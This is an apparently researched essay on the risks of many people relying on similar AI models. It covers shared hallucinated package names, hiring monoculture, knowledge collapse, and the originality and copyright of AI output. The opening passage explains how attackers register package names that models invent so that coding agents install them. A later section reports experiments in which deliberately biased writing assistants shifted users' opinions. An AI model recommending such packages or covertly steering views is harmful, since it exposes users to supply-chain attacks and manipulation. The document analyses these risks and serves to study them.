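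*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated an earlier test for invented package names on newer models. 張 (2026), in *幽靈依賴*, reports that the five models tested invented between 4.62 and 6.10 per cent of the package names they recommended, and that 127 of the invented names came from all five. An attacker who registered one of these 127 names could reach users of any of the models. 張 also describes a security researcher who registered a different invented name that coding agents kept using. Within weeks, 237 software projects had downloaded the package.

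Models can also accept an invented name from a user. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a request for help with a nonexistent package that misled 16 of 17 models. Those 16 models all failed to check whether the package existed, but this does not show that they would have invented the same name themselves.

Evidence from ordinary use is more reassuring. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) looked at code requests from real conversations and found that newer models invented 47 of the 403 Python modules they used. Most of the invented names were one-offs rather than names the models shared, though an attacker needs only a few that recur. The two results are compatible, because a test that puts a very large number of requests to every model will find more shared names than a smaller sample of conversations.

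### Whether one shared system is worse

Researchers call it a *monoculture* when many people rely on one system or on very similar ones, and a *polyculture* when they rely on different ones. The terms come from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field grows the same crop. The comparison suggests that a shared system works better in normal times but fails badly in a crisis.

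*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared system can do harm even without a crisis. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, both firms can have good reason to use the shared ranking even though they would hire better people overall if neither did.

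A small example shows how this can happen. Three candidates are worth 10, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own ranking is correct 80 per cent of the time and reversed otherwise, independently of the other firm's. The shared ranking is correct 88 per cent of the time and reversed otherwise. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
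|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 5.14 | 4.84 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 5.64 | 4.90 |

A firm gains by using the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, their combined value is 9.80, compared with 10.28 when both use their own. With separate rankings, the firms miss the best candidate only if both rankings are wrong, which happens 4 per cent of the time. This rises to 12 per cent with the shared ranking, because the second firm repeats the first one's mistake.

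The result depends on the firms choosing from the same pool, so that one can choose a candidate the other has overlooked. The people asking about medicines do not share a pool in this way. If their errors do not affect one another and nobody compares answers, they are better off with one source that is right 88 per cent of the time than with a thousand that are each right 80 per cent of the time.

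Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that even in hiring the case against a shared system is weaker than it looks. They point out that the model in the 2021 paper, which Raghavan co-wrote, assumes separate rankings have independent errors, whereas people's errors are correlated. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. In the example above, the firms' own rankings lose their advantage once the correlation between their errors exceeds 0.375. At 0.375, both are wrong together 10 per cent of the time, and the shared ranking's greater accuracy makes up for the lost second chance.

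They also argue that competition limits the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates the shared system overlooks. They cite a result that when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the total value is at least half of the best possible. In the example, the total is highest, at 10.49, when one firm uses the shared ranking and the other uses its own. When both use the shared ranking, they still get 93 per cent of that.

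Their most important reply is that one system can pool the information that many separate systems would have used. They simulated a market of 1,000 candidates in which each firm had its own imprecise estimate of every candidate's value. A shared system that averaged all the estimates led to the best hires, because every decision drew on all the information. Separate systems, with each firm using only its own estimates, came a close second. A shared system with only one estimate per candidate did worst.

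Hedden and Raghavan accept that this may be impractical. Pooling would require asking every hiring manager about every candidate, which would defeat much of the purpose of automating the decision. Pooling only the answers of current language models would also gain little, because their errors overlap so much that Kohli's nine models together did no better than the best one. Pooling should help more if it includes sources whose errors have different causes, such as human experts, measurements or records that the models had no access to.

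Shared systems can also affect who bears the errors. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick a quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every rejection was a mistake. Hedden and Raghavan add that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will end up without one whether or not firms share a system. Sharing a system changes who those people are. Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the worry that a shared system would try too few new options, which affects what people learn.

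### Finding and correcting a shared mistake

A shared mistake can be easier to notice. Suppose one in every thousand people who get a wrong answer complains. A mistake that reaches a million people will lead to about 1,000 complaints about the same thing, while 10,000 people who get different wrong answers will make about ten complaints, each about something different. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that investigators may find hiring discrimination easier to trace when every decision comes from one ranking.

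This assumes that people discover the mistake. A bad drug combination may make them ill, but a wrong date or a false account of a historical event may never cause any trouble. Comparing answers won't reveal it either, because everyone has the same one.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to detect shared errors without knowing the right answer. They give each model two opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share an error. In one comparison, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove that at least 11 per cent were. The check misses models that have thoroughly learned a falsehood, because they accept the false claim and reject the true one.

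Once somebody finds the mistake, a single developer may be able to correct it for all later users, which nobody could do for 10,000 unrelated errors. If models from several companies make the same mistake, each company has to correct its own. Sometimes another party can act for everyone. For example, a package registry can block an invented name. Yet 張 reports that 53 of the 127 shared names were still available to attackers after the researcher had disclosed them to the registry.

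Correcting the model also doesn't help people who already have the wrong answer. Someone who asked a chatbot about two medicines last month has no reason to ask again, and will probably never learn that the answer has changed.

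## Whether what people know becomes narrower

What people know can become narrower even when every answer they receive is true. In an example from *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024), quoted by The Decoder, someone asks a chatbot what causes inflation, and it answers "monetary policy". If millions of people get this answer and look no further, fewer of them will hear about supply shocks, wage bargaining or the effect of people's expectations.

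*Epistemic narrowing* means that a population encounters a smaller range of facts, views and questions than before. This can happen even as each person learns more. For example, a thousand people might each have read one book about inflation. Each book stressed two causes, and together the books covered 20. If everyone now reads the same chatbot answer listing five causes, each person reads about more causes than before, but nobody reads about the other 15.

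A narrower range of views is an improvement when people agree on a well-supported one. For example, people are better off if fewer of them come across the claim that vaccines cause autism. Counting claims can't distinguish this from a loss, so someone has to judge whether an expert would miss the claims that have dropped out. Even experts can get this wrong at the time. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades before the evidence persuaded them in the 1960s.

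### Counting claims

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured the range of claims that 27 models make about the world. The models were released between late 2022 and 2025 and came from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemma families. The researchers chose 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, K-pop, and historical events and public figures from 12 countries. They put each topic into the same 200 requests, such as "write me an essay about" it, and collected 1.7 million responses.

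A Llama model then split the responses into about 70 million claims, and another program grouped the claims that implied each other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 saw the fall of the Berlin Wall" would go into one group. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" would go into another, because the first two don't imply the month. The researchers calculated the effective number of claims from these groups, using the same entropy formula as for the effective number of answers.

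Rare claims take longer to turn up, so the result depends on how thoroughly researchers have sampled each source. Wright's team estimated each sample's *coverage*, the chance that one more claim would belong to a group they had already found. This is roughly one minus the share of claims that appeared only once. If 200 of 1,000 claims appeared only once, coverage would be about 80 per cent. The team then discarded claims from the better-covered samples until all the models had equal coverage. They also compared the models with up to 40 web pages per topic from a Google search. These pages had much lower coverage than the models' answers, so the comparison probably understates how varied the pages are.

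| Source of the claims | Effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Average model, from memory | 940 |
| Average model, given web pages to draw on | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Google search | 3,110 |

Every model's claims were less varied than those in the web search results. The search results were 18.7 per cent more varied than GPT-5's answers, which makes GPT-5's answers about 16 per cent less varied than the search results. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) mistakenly gives the second figure as 18.7 per cent.) The search results were more than three times as varied as the answers of the average model working from memory.

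But newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones in every model family except Qwen, and Gemma 3 and GPT-5 showed the largest gains over their predecessors. The study includes no model released in 2026, so the gap may since have narrowed further.

The count includes false claims as well as true ones, so an invented fact counts as a new claim. This makes one result hard to interpret. Small models scored about 219 points higher than medium-sized ones, and large models 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models repeat themselves more because they memorise more. But small models also tend to make more mistakes, which could explain some of their extra variety. Mistakes could also explain some of the variety in the web pages, which nobody checked for accuracy either.

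To find out whose knowledge the models repeat, the researchers also compared the models' claims about local people and events in eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more in five of the countries, and did not reflect the local-language articles more in any of them. Someone who asks in English about another country's history is therefore more likely to get the version written by English speakers.

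### Which topics drop out

*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) examines what post-training removes. The researchers asked the base and post-trained versions of models from eight open families for the best way to deal with climate change. They worded the request in 64 ways and sampled 50 answers to each. They used GPT-5-mini to extract the key terms, then sorted these into 48 topics, partly by hand.

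Post-training made renewable energy far more prominent. In the large post-trained models, the odds that an answer mentioned it were about 45 times the odds in the base models. If a base model mentioned renewables in 20 per cent of its answers, for example, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise the share to 92 per cent. Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy became less likely to appear. Four cheaper commercial models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-5-Nano, mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing much more often than the open models did, but they left out the social and economic alternatives even more consistently.

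Peter and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards technical fixes, which already exists in public debate about the climate. The pattern was less clear in their second test, on poverty and homelessness. Post-training made models more likely to suggest retraining workers, but also universal basic income, which is more than a minor technical fix. It made them less likely to suggest reforms aimed at landlords and pensions.

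How much of this is a loss can be disputed. One request was for the best concrete solution in a single sentence, and renewable energy is a reasonable answer, so a model that gives it every time may be answering well. The harm comes if readers assume the one solution they see is the only serious one. The researchers accept that some narrowing is desirable, because post-training also removes toxic and inaccurate content. They also accept that a base model's answers don't show which topics deserve a mention.

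These results are compatible with the rising variety that Wright's team found, because an essay has room for dozens of claims and a one-sentence answer has room for only one or two. Models' essays can therefore become more varied while their short answers keep naming the same solution. Some of the missing topics returned when the commercial models brainstormed before answering. ClimateGPT, a model trained for climate questions, stayed closest to the base models' range, though it too neglected alternative economic systems.

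### Whether opinions move

People may read the same arguments and still disagree, so the effect on their opinions needs separate evidence. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested this effect in two experiments on 2,582 people (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2026). Dolan describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026).

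In the first study, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some had an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to favour testing, and it suggested phrases of about 24 words as they typed. Afterwards, on a five-point scale, these writers' opinions were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who had written alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions. It was also larger than among people who had only read a list of the assistant's arguments.

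The second experiment had 1,097 participants, who wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. The opinions of those who wrote with the biased assistant moved towards its side, while the opinions of those who wrote alone stayed the same. Telling people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, made no difference. About three quarters of those who received suggestions thought them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

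Nobody knows how long the effect lasts. 刘 reports that surveys still showed it weeks later, but according to Dolan, the gap of several weeks came before the writing task, and the researchers measured only short-term effects.

Other experiments had similar results. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an earlier one with more than 1,500 people, in which those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. Reading AI text can have a similar effect. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages. Those whose page included an AI summary expressed attitudes, intentions and support for policies closer to the summary's position. The effect on attitudes was stronger when the summary was at the top of the page.

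In the writing experiments, the researchers made the assistants biased on purpose. The results show that an assistant can move people's opinions, but not that ordinary assistants all push opinions in the same direction.

Opinions can also shift without becoming more alike. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that shifting 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election, but that could happen with no loss of variety. If one person starts at 2 on the five-point scale and another at 4, and both move up by half a point, they remain two points apart. If each instead moves a quarter of the way towards 5, they end up at 2.75 and 4.25, which is 1.5 points apart. The average shift is half a point in both cases. To show narrowing, researchers would have to report how the spread of opinions changed, or whether people could think of fewer arguments afterwards.

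### How knowledge could collapse

Peterson's paper describes how a modest narrowing could lead to further narrowing. He calls the result *knowledge collapse*, in which people over time have access to less and less of what is known and also come to think that the rest isn't worth looking for. If everyone thinks so, that knowledge goes unused even where it has been preserved.

His model represents what there is to know about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. It works as follows:

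1. In each round, 25 people choose whether to learn in the traditional way, to learn from AI at a discount, or not to learn at all.
2. Traditional learning yields a random point from the whole curve. AI yields a point from the middle only, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which leaves out more than two fifths of the curve.
3. The 100 most recent points make up public knowledge.
4. People earn more if their point brings public knowledge closer to the truth, and they use past earnings to judge which way of learning pays better.
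5. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that public knowledge, as it then stands, covers everything there is to know.

Peterson measures how far public knowledge is from the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 if AI costs as much as traditional learning, 0.22 if AI is 20 per cent cheaper, and 0.40 if it is 50 per cent cheaper. He reports that public knowledge is 2.3 times as far from the truth with the 20 per cent discount as with none.

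People in the model have a reason to resist the collapse, because when everyone neglects the tails, a point found there improves public knowledge a great deal and earns more for the person who finds it. If people notice this quickly, they return to traditional learning and the damage is smaller. The damage is also very small if AI covers the distribution out to two standard deviations. Without new generations, the tails get thinner but the problem does not keep getting worse, so progressive collapse depends on each generation mistaking the remaining knowledge for all there is.

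AI models could go through a similar process much faster than human generations do. Peterson reproduces an example from Shumailov and colleagues, who trained each new generation of a small language model on the previous generation's output. They asked each generation to continue a passage about medieval church towers, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. This process is called *model collapse*, and in its early stages models lose rare content. Adding enough human writing to the training data can prevent collapse under some conditions.

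Filtering out AI-written text may not be enough. *RAG Collapse* (2026), which simulates models that retrieve their own earlier answers, gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them unaided. A detector would correctly classify the article as human writing, but the list of films would still come from ChatGPT. Wright found that models make more varied claims when they can draw on web pages, but that advantage would shrink if the pages came to repeat models' output.

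The evidence for the different steps is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI answers favour common ideas | Observed, though claims have become more varied in most model lines |
| Cheap answers replace other ways of learning | Partly observed |
| People undervalue rare knowledge and stop looking for it | Assumed |
| The population's knowledge narrows | Not yet measured |
| Models trained on model-written text lose rare content | Observed in laboratory experiments, but not established for commercial models |
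| Each generation takes what is left for the whole | Assumed |

As evidence for the second step, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a 25 per cent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Programmers' behaviour has changed, but those who no longer post there may be learning just as much from a chatbot.

The Stack Overflow figure fits better with a second theory, which doesn't require AI answers to be narrow. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) starts from the fact that people who work something out themselves often add a little to what everyone knows. A programmer who spends an afternoon on a bug may post the solution. If an AI agent fixes the bug in a minute, the programmer is better off but posts nothing. Good decisions need general knowledge as well as advice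 about the particular case, so everyone may eventually be worse off if people stop adding to that knowledge. According to a summary by MIT, moderately accurate AI can make people better off in this model, while very accurate AI can make them worse off because it removes more of the reason to learn. If general knowledge falls below a critical level, people learn less, which reduces general knowledge further.

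*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* objects that nobody has measured how much people reduce their effort when AI improves, although the outcome depends on it. The model also assumes that AI can't produce general knowledge. But an AI system that published the solution to every bug it fixed would add to shared knowledge, perhaps faster than the programmers did.

Biologists and anthropologists studied the limits of copying long before chatbots. In Rogers' paradox, copying other people takes less effort than finding things out, but copied information is reliable only if enough people still find things out. Suppose that learning first-hand is worth 6 points after subtracting the effort it takes. Copying is worth more at first, so it spreads, and the information people copy gets worse until copying is worth 6 as well. People are then no better off, on average, than before anyone copied. *Who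 Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) extends this to models that copy from people and from other models. It also describes work by Collins and colleagues in which the paradox disappears if people can override the AI and learn for themselves whenever a copied answer fails. But for many questions, such as what causes inflation, an incomplete answer never visibly fails.

### A good option with an unlucky start

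Narrowing can also stop people from discovering which answers are best. If everyone learns from the same record and chooses whatever looks best in it, a good option that happens to do badly at first may never get another try. Hedden and Raghavan reject most objections to shared systems, but they think this objection is perhaps the most compelling.

Suppose treatment A works 70 per cent of the time and treatment B works 50 per cent of the time. Doctors have tried each on four patients and, by bad luck, A worked only once, while B worked twice. Every doctor who consults this record chooses B, so the record for A stays at 25 per cent. Doctors will go back to A only if B's recorded success rate falls below that, which has about a 5 per cent chance of ever happening. But if ten groups of doctors start with the same eight results and then keep separate records, there is about a 39 per cent chance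 that at least one group will return to A and can then find out that it is better.

Hedden and Raghavan simulated choices of this kind. A thousand people took turns picking one of two options, always choosing the one with the better average so far. In some simulations everyone saw all the earlier results, and in others people were split into groups that saw only their own. The researchers then pooled all the results and checked whether the better option had the better average. It failed to more often when everyone shared one record, no matter how many initial trials people had, and less often as the number of groups increased. The researchers also proved that, over a long enough period, the better option is always more likely to be missed with a shared record than with separate ones.

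The theorem assumes that everyone wants the same thing and always takes the option that looks best. Real people have different tastes, and some ignore recommendations or enjoy taking risks. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that even a little of this variation can produce enough experiments for everyone to learn from. Companies can also experiment deliberately. Google, for example, sometimes shows results that it expects to be worse in order to find out whether they are. This puts the people in the experiment at a disadvantage, just as a customer would be worse off buying a probably inferior car so that future customers could benefit.

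In some markets, people have to explore. Only one firm can hire the top candidate, for example, so the others must try someone else. When Hedden and Raghavan simulated repeated hiring, separate rankings still did better than a single ranking of similar quality, but the advantage again disappeared when everyone's information was pooled.

Chatbot advice is closer to the treatment example, because a million people can follow the same recommendation. Models vary their answers at random, so a few users will hear about A. But others can learn from this only if someone records how A turned out, and a user who tries it usually tells nobody. Those random differences would be useful if doctors published their results or deployers asked users what happened.

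### What people read before

Wright's comparison with 40 web pages shows what a search makes available, but few people read that many. Suppose half of all searchers read only the first result, a quarter read only the second, and the rest each read one of the other 38, split evenly among them. The entropy formula then gives an effective number of about seven pages. If so, the range of claims people actually saw through search would have been much smaller than the study's figure, and chatbots might not have reduced it. Someone who would have read only one page may even see more views in a chatbot's summary.

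But the comparison also overstates the variety a typical chatbot user sees, because it combines answers to 200 different requests and most people ask only once or twice. A fair test would compare what a thousand searchers read with what a thousand chatbot users read, and nobody has done this.

People have also long worried about new media. Peterson mentions that Plato discussed whether writing would harm memory and wisdom, and that the twelfth-century scholar Yeh Meng-te complained that books had made people stop memorising and comparing texts, so that errors spread. After the Second World War, critics feared that a handful of television channels would make everyone alike. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* treats this long record of similar alarms as a reason to doubt the new one about AI.

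The record of earlier technologies is limited evidence, because people can't notice the loss of knowledge that has disappeared completely. They know about some losses only because a trace survived. Peterson points out that Roman concrete survived after its recipe was lost, and that some early Christian writers are known only through texts that denounced them. Still, most of the earlier technologies clearly gave people access to far more knowledge than they took away, and AI could do the same.

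People may also react against cultural uniformity. 刘 reports the view of Alberto Acerbi, an anthropologist at the University of Trento, that small new cultures have kept emerging under globalisation even as the number of languages has fallen. But if AI answers all leave out the same cause of inflation, people won't react against the omission because they won't notice it.

### Data that would settle the question

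There is evidence about models but not about what people know. Researchers could ask large samples of the public the same open-ended questions every year, such as what causes inflation or how a city could reduce homelessness. They could count the effective number of different answers and have specialists mark the wrong ones. Open-ended surveys from before 2022 could provide a baseline.

People's knowledge would be narrowing if sound but less common answers disappeared along with wrong ones, but if only the wrong answers became rarer, people would be converging on better-supported views. To find out whether AI caused either change, researchers would need to compare people who started with similar views but had different access to AI, ideally by giving some of them access at random and following them all for years.

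Knowledge collapse would mean that the range of what people know keeps shrinking, rather than dropping once. In Peterson's model, a population without new generations loses some rare knowledge and then stabilises. If knowledge were collapsing, people who grew up using chatbots would name fewer sound answers than their elders did at the same age. Repeating Wright's count on the same topics for each new generation of models, with false claims removed, would show whether the models' claims were also becoming less varied. So far they have mostly become more varied, the opposite of what a training loop would produce, but the tests cover only about three years.

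## Whether an output can be original if others get it too

When a population draws on fewer ideas, everyone in it may lose something. A person who holds one of the common ideas has a narrower concern about whether it is original and whether they deserve any credit for it. People use "original" in at least four senses. Most human work that is original in one sense is original in the others, so it seldom matters which one a speaker means, but AI output that many people receive can be original in one sense and not in another.

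### Four senses of "original"

Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, distinguished ideas that are new to the person who comes up with them from ideas that nobody has had before. She called the first kind psychologically creative and the second historically creative. A child who works out alone that two odd numbers always add up to an even number has had a psychologically creative idea, though mathematicians have known this for over two thousand years.

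A work has *independent origin* if its maker produced it without copying anyone else. Such a work is usually also new to its maker, but either can be true without the other. In 1976 a US court found that George Harrison had copied the tune of "My Sweet Lord" from an earlier song without realising it. The tune seemed new to him, but it did not originate with him. Conversely, a novelist who writes the same plot for the fifth time has not copied anyone else, but the plot is not new to the novelist.

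A work is *expressive* of its maker if it reflects their own choices, so that someone else in their place would have made something different. A best man's speech may consist of old jokes and still be expressive, because only the groom's brother could have given it.

Of the thousand company owners who ask a chatbot for a motto, three hundred receive the same line. The first owner's line may have been new in the world, and later copies can't change that, but the other 299 were not. This historical newness is the only kind that repetition rules out. Repetition doesn't rule out newness to the maker, because a line can be new to any number of people. But the owners aren't the makers, since they didn't come up with the line, and that would be just as true if only one of them had received it.

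Repetition also doesn't rule out independent origin in principle, because three hundred people could each think of the same five words. Here the lines match because one model wrote them all, so none of the owners originated the line, even though none copied another.

If many users get the same output, that is strong evidence that it isn't an expression of any one of them. When people who run bakeries, garages and law firms all get the same motto, hardly anything in it can depend on what any of them is like.

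The owners arguably wanted only a motto that no current rival was using, which is none of these four things. The slogan of a soap company that closed in 1920 might have worked, even though it would be old and copied.

### Two students with the same essay

Suppose two students who have never met hand in essays with the same thesis and the same three examples in the same order, because both gave the question to a chatbot. Neither copied the other, so it would be false to accuse them of collusion. But a teacher sets an essay to get the student's own reasoning, and doesn't expect an undergraduate to say something no one has said before. Both essays lack that reasoning, and each would lack it even if the other had never been written.

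The match is also weaker evidence of copying than it used to be. Suppose a teacher starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that two students worked together, and that students who work together always produce the same outline. If two students working separately would match one time in a thousand, a match raises the suspicion to 99 per cent. If they would match 64 per cent of the time because both used the same chatbot, a match raises it only to 15 per cent. A word-for-word match over the whole essay would still suggest copying, since even identical requests rarely produce identical long texts.

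A third student who reaches the same outline unaided is worse off than the other two. Her essay originated independently and may express exactly what she thinks, but a reader can't distinguish it from theirs from the text alone.

### Two firms with the same slogan

Two firms that get the same slogan from a chatbot have not knowingly copied anyone, but whether the slogan originated independently depends on where the model got it. Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Provenance Problem* that text drafted with ChatGPT may echo ideas from sources the user has never encountered. If a copywriter at a third company wrote the line years ago and the model learned it from her, both firms are repeating her work. If the line is a stock phrase like "unlock your potential", it probably has no particular author.

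The practical question for the firms is one of trade mark law, which protects a slogan that customers associate with one business. Because that law is meant to prevent confusion among customers, a firm that adopts a rival's established slogan can't defend itself by showing that it thought of the line independently. A slogan that a chatbot gives to many firms is also unlikely to qualify for protection, because customers have no reason to connect it with any one of them.

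### Picking one draft out of fifty

A user who asks for fifty drafts and picks an unusual one seems to have a better claim to originality. In the earlier example, where one answer has an 80 per cent share and ten rare ones have 2 per cent each, anyone who asks for fifty answers has a 64 per cent chance of seeing any particular rare one (1 − 0.98^50) and will almost certainly see several. So how original the choice is depends on how much people's tastes differ.

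| How users choose | Chance that two users end up with the same answer |
|---|---|
| Each takes the first answer | 64% |
| Each picks a favourite from fifty, and all have the same taste | 47% |
| Each picks from fifty, with tastes spread evenly over the rare answers | 10% |

Picking from fifty drafts adds only modest variety if everyone likes the same oddity. When tastes differ, each person's choice reflects something about them, though the draft itself does not, just as an art collection can reflect the taste of a collector who painted none of it.

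### Two laboratories with the same discovery

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting yes-or-no switches to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three switches. It held that in the worst case every extra switch multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, dates the core discovery to 16 October, when Anthropic's model found its algorithm. No proof had been published then for it to copy, and none would be for another ten days. Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, also describes the two results as independent.

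"Independent" here means that neither system copied the other, though both presumably learned from much the same published research. Newton and Leibniz had also read many of the same mathematicians, and historians credit both with inventing calculus. A shared background would matter if someone took the agreement as evidence, as with two chatbots that approve the same pair of medicines. A proof doesn't need agreement to support it, because a computer can check every step.

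Nobody expects a theorem to express its discoverer, so only newness in history is at stake in this case. The loss is small, because whoever came second still refuted the hypothesis. It is harder to say who made the discovery. According to 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), Anthropic's paper lists Claude as its only author and states that no human intervened in finding the core algorithm.

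### What copyright requires

Copyright requires independent origin and a little creativity, but not novelty. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court imagined two poets who, each unaware of the other, compose identical poems. Both poems are original even though they aren't novel, so each poet has a copyright. Neither poet infringes the other's copyright, because infringement requires copying. Under patent law, by contrast, the patent generally goes to whoever applies first, and someone who later invents the same device independently can still infringe it.

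Two people who receive matching text from a chatbot differ from the poets, who wrote their poems themselves. US law protects only what a human has authored, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the system determines how they are expressed. As an example, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The system determined the cat's colouring and pose, and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different cat.

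Some people who wrote to the Office argued that repeated revision should count, since a painter also keeps dabbing until the picture looks right. The Office disagreed. It compared revising a prompt to "re-rolling" dice, and noted that US copyright does not reward effort in itself. Others compared AI images to Jackson Pollock's splattered paintings. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, layers and placement of the paint, and applied it with his own movements.

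The Office thus treats varied output as a sign that the user lacks control. Getting the same motto every time doesn't show that the user has control, however. The Office also holds that the degree of control matters, not predictability, and a user can predict a result without controlling it. If a user controls an output, it should stay roughly the same when only chance changes, and it should change when the user wants something different. The cat fails the first test because it varies by chance, while a motto that comes back whatever the owner writes about the company fails the second.

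The Office also rejects the claim of the user who picked one draft out of fifty. It quotes the Kernochan Center, a copyright centre at Columbia University, which says that the "selection of a single output is not itself a creative act". The law professor Daniel Gervais told the Office that such a user is like someone who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery, which doesn't make them its author. Japanese guidelines from 2024 are more open on this point, listing the number of attempts and the user's selection among several outputs as factors that bear on protection.

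US users can still own what they add. The Office registered an image that an artist had generated from her own drawing of a mask and roses, but the registration covers only the parts of her drawing still visible in it. It also registered the text and arrangement of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not the AI-generated pictures. Two people who rewrite the same chatbot draft would therefore each own their changes, and anyone could use the original draft. The mottos would probably get no protection even if people had written them, because copyright rarely covers such short phrases.

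### Court decisions

The clearest case US courts have ruled on is that of Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who tried to register copyright in an image he described as the work of a machine acting autonomously. The US Copyright Office refused, a federal court agreed in 2023, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Because Thaler claimed no creative role, the case did not determine how much prompting would be enough for copyright.

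*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises that question. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make an image with Midjourney, an image generator, and won first place at the Colorado State Fair. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he argues that the software is no different from a camera, and US courts have protected photographs since the nineteenth century. In January 2026 the Copyright Office asked the court to uphold its refusal to register the image. The case was still pending in late May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

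The Beijing Internet Court had already accepted an argument like Allen's in November 2023, when it protected an image that a man had made with Stable Diffusion, another image generator. It found that his choice of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments reflected his own "intellectual achievements". The ruling does not bind other Chinese courts, but if they followed it, two people who separately arrived at matching images could each own theirs, like the two poets. Either would find it hard to prove that someone else had copied their image, for the same reason that the teacher would find it hard to prove collusion.

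### What it means to own an output

Developers' terms often say that users own what the chatbot writes. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use assigned the user the company's rights, "if any", in an output. They also warned that output "may not be unique" and that other users might receive similar output, which the assignment did not cover.

Ownership in this sense is OpenAI's promise not to claim the text. A user can print the motto, sell it or put it on a van without asking OpenAI. But the promise can't create a copyright that the law withholds, and it doesn't bind anyone outside the agreement. All three hundred users could truthfully say they own the motto, but none could use that ownership to stop the others from printing it. People usually expect ownership to include the right to keep others from using what they own, but the terms can't give users that right.

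### Why credit is harder to earn than blame

A person can lack any legal right to a text and still deserve praise for it, or have the right and deserve none. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, argue that AI makes praise harder to earn but leaves people as open to blame as before. The core passage, which Philosophical Disquisitions' *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023) quotes, amounts to this argument:

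1. People can deserve blame for a bad result that they did not intend, if they were reckless or negligent.
2. People deserve credit for a good result only if they made some effort, showed some talent or sacrificed something to bring it about.
3. Generative AI lets people produce good text with little effort, talent or sacrifice.
4. People can still use that text carelessly, for example by publishing it unchecked.
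5. So someone may deserve blame for a harmful AI text, but little or no credit for a good one that took no more work.

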